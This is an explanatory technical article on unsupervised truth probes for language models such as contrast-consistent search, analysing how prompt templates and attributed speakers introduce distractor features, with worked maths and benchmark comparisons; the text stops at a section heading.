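# Varying prompt templates and attributed speakers in unsupervised truth probing

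## How a truth probe is trained without labels

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from a language model's internal state just after the model has processed the statement. Researchers train it without examples labeled "true" or "false". *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). The feature that such a probe detects can depend on how the experimenter words the question and whether the text mentions somebody's opinion of the answer. One proposed remedy is to use many wordings and many speakers, in the hope that the feature that stays the same across all of them is truth.

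### Activations, probes and the trouble with labels

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, which is a list of often several thousand numbers called activations. The vector at the last token can carry information about all the text before it.

A probe takes such a vector as input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of all possible activations. If true statements tend to lie towards one end of that direction and false ones towards the other, the probe can separate them. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

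A probe's weights are usually fitted to statements that people have already judged true or false. Burns and colleagues wanted a method for cases where those judgments are poor or missing. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. A probe fitted to the same people's judgments would presumably share their mistakes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this problem may get worse as people apply language models to more complex work, where human feedback is less reliable.

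Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, give another reason to train without labels, which is that a label-free probe does not assume that the model's truth values agree with those of human annotators. A labelled probe is trained to match the annotators' labels, even if the model represents a sentence as true and the annotators marked it false.

CCS uses logical consistency instead of labels. The answer to a clear-cut question such as "Are cats mammals?" cannot be both yes and no, so any feature of the activations that represents truth should flip when the answer flips. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to behave this way. They also noted that the model must be able to evaluate the statement and must do so while processing it, since otherwise its activations would contain no truth feature for a probe to find.

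### One movie review, start to finish

Burns and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a one-line review, "I loved this movie." The experimenter puts it into a template, a fixed wording with one gap for the review and another for the answer. This template asks whether the sentiment of the quoted review is positive or negative, and it ends with the answer. Filling the answer gap once with "positive" and once with "negative" gives a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the final word, written $x^+$ and $x^-$. One is true and the other false, and the experimenter does not need to know which.

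The experimenter then runs each text through the model separately, keeps the activations at the last token, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, and repeats this for several hundred other reviews. For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples, trained on 60 percent and tested on the rest.

The two vectors of a pair differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". The difference in the last word is large and useless. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "positive" and 0 to every text ending in "negative" would be perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, and it would classify every review as positive. To take this difference out, the experimenter computes the mean activation of all texts ending in "positive", $\mu^+$, and the mean of all texts ending in "negative", $\mu^-$, and subtracts each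 mean from its own group:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

Subtracting each group's own mean centres both groups on zero, so they no longer form two clusters. Subtracting a single mean from both groups would leave the gap between them. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, which matters less. When they use several templates, they repeat the subtraction for each one. This per-template normalization removes whatever a template's wording adds equally to every text in a group.

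Subtracting the mean works best when the data includes both positive and negative reviews. If every review were positive, the texts ending in "positive" would all be true, and subtracting their mean should remove truth along with the word. Canavan and colleagues tested the equivalent with solutions to school mathematics problems. CCS did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions, but when trained only on incorrect ones, it did about as well as on a balanced set or better, which they call surprising.

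The probe turns each normalized vector into a score,

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ that make the sum of two losses small, averaged over all contrast pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

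The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss asks for at least one score near zero. The confidence loss alone would also have a trivial solution, a score of zero for everything. Some invented scores for the review show how the two work together. The last column is the prediction, the average of the two estimates that the answer is "positive":

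$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right].$$

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum | Prediction $\tilde p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If $\tilde p$ is above 0.5, the probe classifies "I loved this movie." as "positive", subject to the question about the sign discussed below.

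The original confidence loss has a small flaw, because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. A probe forced to give everything the same score would do best at 0.4, although nothing about the task favours low scores. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) therefore take the minimum over $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, which treats scores near 0 and 1 alike.

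Training starts from random weights and gradually improves them. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which again needs no labels. The starting weights can matter a good deal. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using the model Llama-2-7b. On simple statements about cities, accuracy was 99 percent with almost no variation. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averaged 71 percent with a standard deviation of 14 points.

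### The PCA probe and the pull of salient features

Burns and colleagues also describe a simpler probe, which they call CRC-TPC and most later work calls the PCA probe. It uses the same normalized contrast pairs. The experimenter computes the difference $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$ for each pair, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Reviews whose difference falls on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and the rest get the other. The reasoning is that the halves of a pair are nearly identical apart from their truth, so most of what remains after normalization should relate to truth.

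The PCA procedure doesn't require scores to add up to one, yet its probe came close to CCS in accuracy. Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that the confidence loss pushes CCS towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, which PCA finds directly. The loss favours scores near 0 or 1, and these require the weighted sum inside the sigmoid to be large in magnitude. For weights of a given overall length, that happens only along high-variance directions.

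Removing one loss at a time shows how much each contributes. Without the consistency loss, accuracy rose from 93 to 94 percent on Amazon product reviews and fell from 87 to 81 percent on IMDb movie reviews. Without the confidence loss, it fell to 67 percent on Amazon and 60 percent on IMDb. Burns and colleagues included the confidence loss to rule out the trivial solution, but other ways of ruling it out did not make up for the missing loss, so the confidence loss must have some further effect.

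This makes both probes depend on salience. A feature of the input is salient if it accounts for much of the variance in the activations. Truth is often salient enough for either method to find. But a dataset may also contain a distractor, which is a salient feature other than the truth of the answer. If a probe learns the distractor instead, there are no labelled examples to correct it.

### Which side means "true"

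The first two rows of the table have the same loss and opposite predictions. Swapping the two scores in every pair leaves both losses unchanged, so CCS can separate the true texts from the false ones but cannot determine which group is true. The PCA probe has the same limitation, because a direction of greatest variance can point either way.

Burns and colleagues sketch a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups is the true one. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false. The statement that joins them with "and" is then false too, so the group it falls into is the false one. This requires a model that handles such combinations well. For their own evaluation, Burns and colleagues instead used labels and took the higher of the two possible accuracies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does the same for its CCS baseline.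 Farquhar and colleagues also use labels to choose the true group, a step they call truth-disambiguation.

Both probes date from 2022, and researchers are still testing them in 2026 and choosing the sign in much the same way. Canavan and colleagues ran both on Llama 3.1 models and pick the direction with the higher AUROC, a measure of how reliably true items score above false ones. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes CCS among 16 detectors of false or unsupported model output and uses training labels only to orient the CCS score.

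Published accuracies for these "unsupervised" probes therefore usually include one bit of supervision. This help is modest, but when the evaluation takes the better of two accuracies, no probe can score below 50 percent, and one with random weights will tend to score slightly above that. The evaluation as a whole depends more heavily on labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that a probe's failures may go unnoticed where people have no correct answers to compare with, which is where they would most want to use one.

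### The wording and the speaker

Two choices about the text of the prompt have no principled basis. One is the choice of template. For the IMDb reviews alone, Burns and colleagues used 13 templates, most of them from an existing collection. One of their own ends with an unfinished sentence about the sentiment of the example, and another uses a question about which of the two sentiments it has. Both wordings are natural, and neither loss gives a reason to prefer one. Normalization subtracts a mean, which removes what a wording adds equally to all reviews. But a wording can also change how the model processes each particular review, and normalization does not undo that. Farquhar and colleagues describe the template as a free variable with a significant effect on the outcome.

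The other choice is whether the prompt mentions a speaker. Farquhar and colleagues tested two quite different ways of doing this, both with a character called Alice.

The first kind of prompt includes Alice's opinion but doesn't ask for it. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on movie reviews, gives the review, and then states her opinion in a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive." It next asks "What do you think?" and begins the answer with "I think it is". The two halves of the contrast pair differ in the word that completes this answer. If the review is "I loved this movie." and Alice thinks it is negative, the correct answer is still "positive".

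Alice's opinion can still mislead a probe. Exactly one half of each pair repeats her word, so agreement with Alice flips between the halves just as truth does. A probe that detects this agreement can have a very low CCS loss, and normalization does not remove the feature when her opinion varies from review to review. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the probes often tracked Alice's opinion. They add that such a probe may detect only whether her word matches the word in that half, rather than what she believes.

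In the second kind of prompt, the model has to continue Alice's own answer. The prompt shows her sorting short texts by topic, choosing between two topics each time, and its last line starts with "Alice says" and stops partway through her quoted reply. The contrast pair completes that reply. In one version of the prompt, her earlier answers are all correct. In another, she is an anti-capitalist who deliberately answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company. If the new text is about a company, the completed line can then be a good prediction of what Alice would say but a wrong classification of the text. "True" could mean either that the line matches what Alice would say or that it classifies the text correctly, and a probe that follows Alice's answer may be tracking the first meaning accurately. An opinion that is only reported in the prompt doesn't create this ambiguity, because the correct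 answer does not depend on it.

A single prompt can change both the wording and the attributed speaker. For a question-answering dataset, Farquhar and colleagues borrowed a prompt that opens with careful instructions to a "Professor Smith" and then introduces the professor's responses. To separate the two changes, they also tested the instructions without the professor.

Whether "I loved this movie." is a positive review does not depend on the prompt template or on a speaker named in the prompt, such as Alice. A feature specific to one template or speaker should therefore stop being useful to a probe when the template or speaker changes. Burns and colleagues trained on all of a dataset's templates together, normalizing each template separately, but the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss does not use the fact that two differently worded pairs concern the same review. Later proposals average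 over the versions of a question or penalize a probe for scoring them differently. All of these approaches raise the question of whether a probe that must work across many templates and speakers will stop relying on features specific to each and still track truth.

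## Mathematical analysis: which features agreement across templates removes

Requiring a probe to give the same answer in every template can rule out a feature only if that feature changes between templates. A property of the question itself, such as the length of a review or the political leaning of a claim, stays the same in every template, so a probe that tracks it can meet the requirement as easily as one that tracks truth. This follows from a short theorem about the CCS loss. Whether the requirement rules out a feature that does change depends on the feature's strength, the number of templates, and how the experimenter combines the versions of each question.

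### Any yes/no property gives a perfect CCS loss

Take any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to every question $q_i$. It could assign 1 to reviews of more than 100 words, or it could follow a coin toss for each review. Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues states that some probe reaches the lowest possible CCS loss and classifies every question exactly as $h$ does. The proof consists of writing down the probe:

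$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

Inserting these scores into the two losses gives

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0.$$

The confidence loss is zero because one of the numbers $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ is always 0. The prediction is

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right] = h(q_i).$$

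Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better than zero loss. The proof doesn't depend on what $h$ means, so the rule could be "the review is positive" or "the review has more than 100 words". In practice a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach zero loss.

Theorem 2 extends the result to probes with imperfect scores. For any probe and any rule $g$, there is another probe that classifies questions according to $g$ and has the same loss. Its scores match the original's, except that each score $s$ becomes $1 - s$ on questions where the original's classification differs from $g$.

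Suppose a probe gives a review the scores 0.8 and 0.1, which makes the review "positive", but $g$ classifies it as "negative". The replacement scores are 0.2 and 0.9. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is 0.01 for both. The symmetric confidence loss is also the same, because it depends on how close the nearest score is to 0 or 1, and that distance is 0.1 for both pairs. The original confidence loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.04, which is why Farquhar and colleagues prove the theorem for the symmetric version. The replacement can flip any prediction except one of exactly 0.5, which stays the same.

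### Several templates do not change this

Farquhar and colleagues state both theorems for one contrast pair per question. The step to several templates is an inference from Theorem 1, and it is a short one. Write $x_{i,t}^+$ and $x_{i,t}^-$ for the two halves of question $i$ in template $t$, and use the same probe as before in every template. Each pair then has zero loss, and the predictions in any two templates $t$ and $t'$ differ by

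$$\tilde p_t(q_i) - \tilde p_{t'}(q_i) = h(q_i) - h(q_i) = 0.$$

An invariance penalty, a term in the training objective that increases when versions of the same question get different scores, is therefore also zero. Adding templates adds conditions, but every property of the question satisfies all of them.

An invariance penalty does penalize a probe for following a feature that varies between versions of a question. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin for every version of every review to decide whether "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". A probe that follows Alice's opinion will give different answers on about half of all pairs of versions, so its penalty will be large. But if the experimenter tosses the coin once per review and uses the result in every template, the opinion becomes a property of the question, and the penalty on the same probe is zero. Whether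 agreement can remove Alice's opinion therefore depends on how the experimenter assigns it.

The experimenter cannot vary some properties by changing the template. A political claim has the same leaning in any wording. Which answer most people would give to a question about a common misconception also stays the same, and this case is more worrying because being the popular answer so closely resembles being true. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps predict what those people write, and expect such features to satisfy the same consistency conditions as knowledge.

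Experiments with images show a similar pattern. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) studies networks that learn from pairs of views of the same scene. When the two views differed in their hues, the learned representation predicted the object's class perfectly (a score of 1.00) and its position almost perfectly (0.88 to 0.98), but the hues poorly (0.00 to 0.34). The network largely discarded what varied between views and kept other properties of the scene, whether or not they were of interest.

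### Why training favours salient features

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or even that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can track review length on new reviews only if the model's activations contain the length in a linearly readable form.

This is a weak restriction on the training questions. With a few hundred contrast pairs and several thousand activations per text, a linear probe usually has enough weights to fit almost any assignment of answers, although most such fits would fail on new questions. The loss alone therefore does not determine the result. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the result to inductive biases, meaning whatever leads training to one solution rather than another that fits equally well. These biases may depend on the prompt, the model and the optimization algorithm.

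An identity from Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, helps to explain why the preference is so often for salient features. Choose a direction in activation space, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the two normalized halves of a contrast pair along it. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E(X^2) + E(Y^2)}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\, 2E(XY)}_{\text{consistency}} \; - \; \left(E(X) - E(Y)\right)^2.$$

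Normalization makes both means zero, so the last term vanishes. The first part is large when the halves lie far from zero, as they must for a probe to give scores near 0 or 1. The second is positive when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, as they must for the scores to add up to one.

If the halves always lie at 2 and −2, in either order, the variance is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. If they lie at 0.5 and −0.5, the variance is 1. If both halves lie at 2 for some questions and both at −2 for others, the variance is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0, however much the activations vary from question to question.

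The PCA probe picks the direction with the greatest variance of this kind, so it maximizes the sum of the two parts. CCS does so only approximately, because the sigmoid flattens out. Moving the weighted sum from 4 to 8 raises the score only from 0.982 to 0.9997. Doubling the weights has the same effect on the score as doubling the activations, so with large enough weights CCS could reach a low loss on a weak feature. Its preference for salient features probably comes from limited training, since a strong feature needs smaller weights, which gradient descent reaches sooner. This would make the preference weaker than the PCA probe's and more dependent on the random initialization.

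Even so, when Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods' predictions question by question, the methods always agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

Canavan and colleagues provide recent evidence that training can select a salient property of the question itself. They used LIAR, a dataset of public political statements with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method they tested, including CCS and the PCA probe, gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combine many PCA directions. By the inference from Theorem 1, agreement across templates cannot exclude a feature like political leaning.

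### How a word in both halves can enter their difference

Probes can learn distractors that the variance identity seems to rule out. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the others. Both members of a contrast pair received the same word, so a feature that depends only on this word has the same value in both and cancels in their difference. The probes still often learned to separate Banana reviews from Shed reviews.

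The explanation involves a combination of two features called exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Write $+1$ for "positive" and for "Banana", and $-1$ for "negative" and for "Shed". The product of the two numbers then carries the same information as the XOR:

| End of the text | Answer word | Random word | Product (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
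| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Subtracting the second half of each pair from the first gives 2 for the answer word in both Banana and Shed reviews, and subtracting the mean removes this constant. The random word gives 0. The product of the answer-word and random-word values gives 2 for Banana reviews and −2 for Shed reviews, so its mean is zero and normalization does not remove it. If the model has a direction for this product, a probe along that direction classifies reviews by their random word and gives the two halves of every pair opposite scores, as CCS requires.

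Alice's opinion can enter in the same way. Whether her word matches the answer word is again a product of two such numbers.

Truth also has this form. The completed text "I loved this movie. [...] positive" is true because the review's sentiment matches the answer word, so a normalization that removed all products with the answer word would also remove truth.

Laurito and colleagues split the vector difference between the halves into four parts: the answer word, the combination of the answer word with the random word, truth, and the combination of truth with the random word. Subtracting the mean removes the first part. The second part has one value for Banana reviews and another for Shed reviews. The mean lies halfway between them, so subtracting it leaves half their difference, with a plus sign for one word and a minus sign for the other. Both parts that involve truth remain because their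 signs average to zero. As a remedy, Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalization, which also removes the second part by subtracting a separate mean for each group of similar questions.

All of this assumes that models represent such combinations linearly. Marks (2024) tried to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* but found evidence for it. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations. A linear probe could read the XOR of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains *not*" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for it. After Marks subtracted separate means from the negated and unnegated statements, much as CCS does for the two halves of a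 pair, a linear probe could no longer detect the negation but could still read the XOR.

The effect may be weaker with other data and models. A commenter who tried the same thing with Amazon reviews and another model got over 90 percent accuracy for the speaker and the sentiment separately, but at most 75 percent for their XOR.

XOR features also tend to be less salient than the features they combine. In Marks's data, negation dominated the direction of greatest variance and the speaker dominated the third direction, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a possible reason, based on a small artificial network. A linear readout of one input needed weights of at most 4, whereas a readout of the XOR of two inputs needed weights of up to 40/3. Training that penalizes large weights will therefore usually favor the simple feature.

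This protects ordinary labelled probes somewhat, but probably CCS and the PCA probe less. Normalization removes the answer word, and taking the difference between the halves cancels the random word, which eliminates the simple features these two probes would otherwise have picked. The main remaining alternatives to truth are other features that flip between the halves.

### What normalizing each template removes

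A simple model of the difference between the halves makes it possible to follow several templates at once. For question $i$ in template $t$, write

$$D_{i,t} = m_t + \tau_i\, u + s\, d_{i,t}\, v.$$

Here $m_t$ is an offset that the template adds to every question, such as the effect of its answer words. $\tau_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the correct answer, and $u$ is the truth direction. The distractor has strength $s$, direction $v$ and sign $d_{i,t}$, which is also $+1$ or $-1$. Both $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. The distractor could be Alice's opinion, which enters the difference through the XOR.

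If both answers and both opinions occur equally often within a template, the mean of $D_{i,t}$ over its questions is $m_t$. Per-template normalization subtracts this mean, removing the offset but leaving the distractor term unchanged in the result, $\tau_i u + s\, d_{i,t}\, v$.

Suppose the offset along $v$ is 5, and Alice's opinion adds 3 if she calls a review positive and subtracts 3 if she calls it negative. The differences along $v$ are then 8 and 2. If she calls half the reviews in the template positive, the mean difference is 5, and normalization turns the differences into 3 and −3. If she calls every review positive, all the differences are 8 and normalization turns them into 0. If she calls 80 percent of the reviews positive, normalization leaves 1.2 for those reviews and −4.8 for the rest, with a variance of 5.76 instead of the 9 from an even split.

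Normalizing each template separately prevents a probe from learning to tell templates apart by their offsets. Suppose one template has an offset of 5 and another has an offset of −5. Their overall mean is 0, so subtracting it from both would leave the offsets unchanged.

### Pooling and averaging

After normalizing each template, the experimenter can use the versions of a question in two simple ways, which can produce different probes. Pooling puts the contrast pairs from all templates into one training set and treats each pair as a separate example. Averaging activations takes the mean of the normalized differences over all versions of a question, so each question supplies one example.

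The following example for the PCA probe is an illustration under stated assumptions and not a measurement. Truth has strength 1 and the distractor has strength $s = 3$. Their directions are orthogonal, both signs of each occur equally often and independently, and there is no noise. The truth direction is the same in all $k$ templates. Under these conditions the PCA probe learns whichever of the two features has the larger variance. Truth always has variance 1, because neither pooling nor averaging changes a sign that is the same in every version of a question. The variance of the distractor depends on how it varies:

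- **Fixed for each question.** Every version has the same value, 3 or −3. The variance is 9 with pooling, and averaging identical numbers leaves it at 9.
- **Redrawn independently for each version.** Each pair still has the value 3 or −3, so the pooled variance is 9. Averaging $k$ independent values divides the variance by $k$, which gives $9/k$.
- **Present in one template only.** Only one pair in $k$ has the value 3 or −3, and the rest have 0, so the pooled variance is $9/k$. Averaging turns the value into $3/k$ or $-3/k$, with a variance of $9/k^2$.

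| Distractor | Pooled, k = 4 | Averaged, k = 4 | Pooled, k = 10 | Averaged, k = 10 | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each question | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | never |
| Redrawn for each version | 9 | 2.25 | 9 | 0.9 | only if averaged, with k > 9 |
| In one template only | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.09 | pooled with k > 9, averaged with k > 3 |

With four templates, truth outweighs only the distractor that occurs in a single template, and only under averaging. With ten templates, truth also outweighs that distractor under pooling, and it narrowly outweighs the redrawn distractor under averaging. The number of templates needed grows quickly with the distractor's strength. For a redrawn distractor of strength $s$, averaging requires more than $s^2$ templates, so a distractor of strength 5 would require at least 26.

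A distractor of strength 3 is plausible. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the share of variance in a model's activations along a labelled truth direction and along the largest direction orthogonal to it. For simple statements about cities, the truth direction had 17 percent of the variance and the other direction had 29 percent. For sums with one operation, the shares were 1 and 33 percent. Across all nine tasks, the other direction had between about 0.6 and 57 times as much variance as the truth direction, compared with 9 times in the example. However, these figures come from single statements, and some of the competing variance might cancel in the difference between the halves of a contrast pair.

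The pooled variance of any feature is the variance between questions plus the variance between versions of the same question. For the redrawn distractor with ten templates, these are 0.9 and 8.1. Averaging activations discards the variance between versions. An invariance penalty, like the one in the later VINC-S objective, keeps it in the calculation but counts it against the feature. A distractor that is fixed for each question doesn't vary between versions, so neither approach can reduce it, as already inferred from Theorem 1.

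Averaging the probe's scores after training cannot change which direction the probe has learned. In the example, a PCA probe trained on pooled pairs learns the redrawn distractor, which has variance 9. Averaging its scores over ten versions of a review then just averages random opinions, which contain no information about the review. Averaging scores can still help a probe that has learned mostly truth and a little of the distractor, because the random part partly cancels.

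### Counterbalancing the distractor

An experimenter who knows what the distractor is can use counterbalancing instead of relying on chance, pairing each question equally often with each of the opposing opinions. If "I loved this movie." appears once with "Alice thinks it is positive" and once with "Alice thinks it is negative", the distractor averages $(3 - 3)/2 = 0$. Two versions are therefore enough to cancel it exactly, whereas with ten versions whose opinions are chosen by independent coin tosses, only about a quarter of the reviews would have exactly five opinions of each sort.

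The cancellation depends on averaging. If each template contains a mixture of both opinions and the experimenter pools the pairs, every pair still has the value 3 or −3 and the variance remains 9. The cancellation also depends on Alice's opinion having the same effect in both versions. If its strength is 3 in one template and 2 in the other, and the experimenter randomly assigns the two opinions to the templates for each review, averaging leaves a value of 0.5 or −0.5. The variance is then 0.25, still well below that of truth.

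The experimenter can also remove the opinion without averaging, by treating the texts in which Alice says "positive" as one template and those in which she says "negative" as another. Her opinion is then constant within each template, so it becomes part of the offset $m_t$, which per-template normalization subtracts. Under the assumptions of the example, this removes the distractor even with pooling.

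Both approaches work only if the experimenter knows about the distractor and can reverse it. Reversing an opinion that the experimenter inserted is easy, but the experimenter cannot reverse the political leaning of a claim without producing a different claim.

### When the truth direction changes with the template

The example has so far assumed that truth has the same direction in every template. If the direction varies, averaging weakens truth as well. Let $u_t$ be the truth direction in template $t$, and let $c$ be the cosine between any two of these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. The averaged truth feature then has variance

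$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} u_t \right\rVert^2 = \frac{k + k(k-1)c}{k^2} = \frac{1 + (k-1)c}{k}.$$

For ten templates and $c = 0.5$, this is 0.55. The redrawn distractor's averaged variance is again larger, at 0.9. For truth to have the larger variance with ten templates, $c$ would have to be above 0.89. With $c = 0.5$, the experimenter would need at least 18 templates, and with $c = 0$ no number would be enough. Pooling does not avoid the problem, because truth's largest pooled variance along any single direction is also 0.55.

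The result depends on another assumption, that the distractor keeps the same direction across templates while truth does not. If the distractor's directions in different templates also had a pairwise cosine of 0.5, its largest averaged variance would fall to 0.495, slightly below truth's.

The size of $c$ seems to depend on which templates the experimenter compares. Poulis and colleagues trained probes with truth labels on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and on the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple factual statements, the two truth directions were almost orthogonal in many layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the directions for several differently worded questions of this kind were closely aligned. The final "Answer:" could matter more than the question itself, since without it the direction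 stayed close to that of the bare statement.

Two trained probes can have a low cosine even if the model represents truth the same way, since several directions may separate the same statements. But Poulis and colleagues also found that, in some layers, probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy on the other template. Changing the task also seems to matter. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports cosines mostly below 0.5 between probes trained on different datasets, with values above 0.7 for two similar sets of trivia questions.

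These results suggest that a single average value of $c$ can hide distinct groups of templates. Suppose five templates share one truth direction and five others share a second, orthogonal direction. The averaged truth feature then has a variance of 0.5, again less than the redrawn distractor's 0.9. Using only templates from one group would restore its variance to 1. But similar templates may also share more distractors, and a distractor that takes the same value in every version of a question keeps its full variance of 9.

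## Benchmark comparisons of one template with many

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on many templates from the start, so accuracy figures for multi-template probes are easy to find. Comparisons with single-template probes are much rarer, and the most direct one showed little difference.

### The original results with pooled templates

Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 templates for each of ten datasets, nine on average, which they said was meant to reduce sensitivity to the prompt. The datasets cover sentiment, topics, inference between sentences, story endings, question answering and common sense. The six models were T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For each model and dataset, they normalized every template separately and trained one CCS probe on the pooled contrast pairs. With 600 training questions and nine templates, a probe was trained on about 5,400 pairs, but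 pooling did not reward consistent answers to the same question across templates.

The main baseline, calibrated zero-shot, takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that half of the predictions go to each answer. The averages below leave out T0 because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Average standard deviation across templates (points) |
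|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| PCA probe | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| CCS trained on all ten datasets at once | 71.5 | 3.7 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

Burns and colleagues put the standard error of these mean accuracies at no more than about 0.8 points, so the four-point lead of CCS over calibrated zero-shot is unlikely to be chance. But the lead varies a lot between models. It was 12.7 points for T5 and 1.7 for UnifiedQA, while CCS was 2.2 points behind for RoBERTa. The labelled probe was also much more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the answers that CCS did not find, even with nine templates.

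In these results, the probe trained on all ten datasets comes closest to testing the effect of adding templates. It was trained on roughly ten times as many templates as an ordinary CCS probe, but its mean accuracy was only 0.3 points higher and its spread across templates was larger, doubling from 3.0 to 6.0 points for T5. T0 was an exception, with accuracy rising from 77.6 to 84.8 percent. However, the additional templates came with new tasks, and truth directions can differ between tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of templates.

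### What the spread across templates measures

Burns and colleagues computed the probe's accuracy with each template, took the standard deviation of those accuracies for each model and dataset, and averaged the results to get 3.2 points. They describe the drop from 6.1 to 3.2 as cutting prompt sensitivity in half.

That description applies only to how one shared probe performs on the templates it was trained on. Measuring how much probes trained on different templates disagree would require training a separate probe on each template and testing them all on the same questions.

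A probe's accuracy can also vary little between templates even when its answers often change. Suppose a probe is right on 80 percent of reviews in each of two templates, so the spread is zero. If it never gets the same review wrong in both templates, its answers differ on 40 percent of the reviews. A probe that tracks review length could score 50 percent in every template, and its spread would also be zero.

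It is also unclear how much of the reduction comes from training on many templates. Calibration alone lowers the zero-shot spread from 6.9 to 6.1 points, and per-template normalization may help CCS similarly by removing a template's overall bias towards one answer. The two effects cannot be separated because the same table does not include a single-template probe.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues did test probes on unfamiliar templates. They trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on the others, which have their own templates and often different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy, slightly above the 71.2 percent for training and testing on the same dataset. This is decent evidence that the Amazon probe had not merely learned features of its own templates. But Amazon was a favourable choice, since simpler tasks tended to transfer best.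 They also normalized each dataset separately, which adapts the activations to the new data without labels.

### How much probes differ without a change of template

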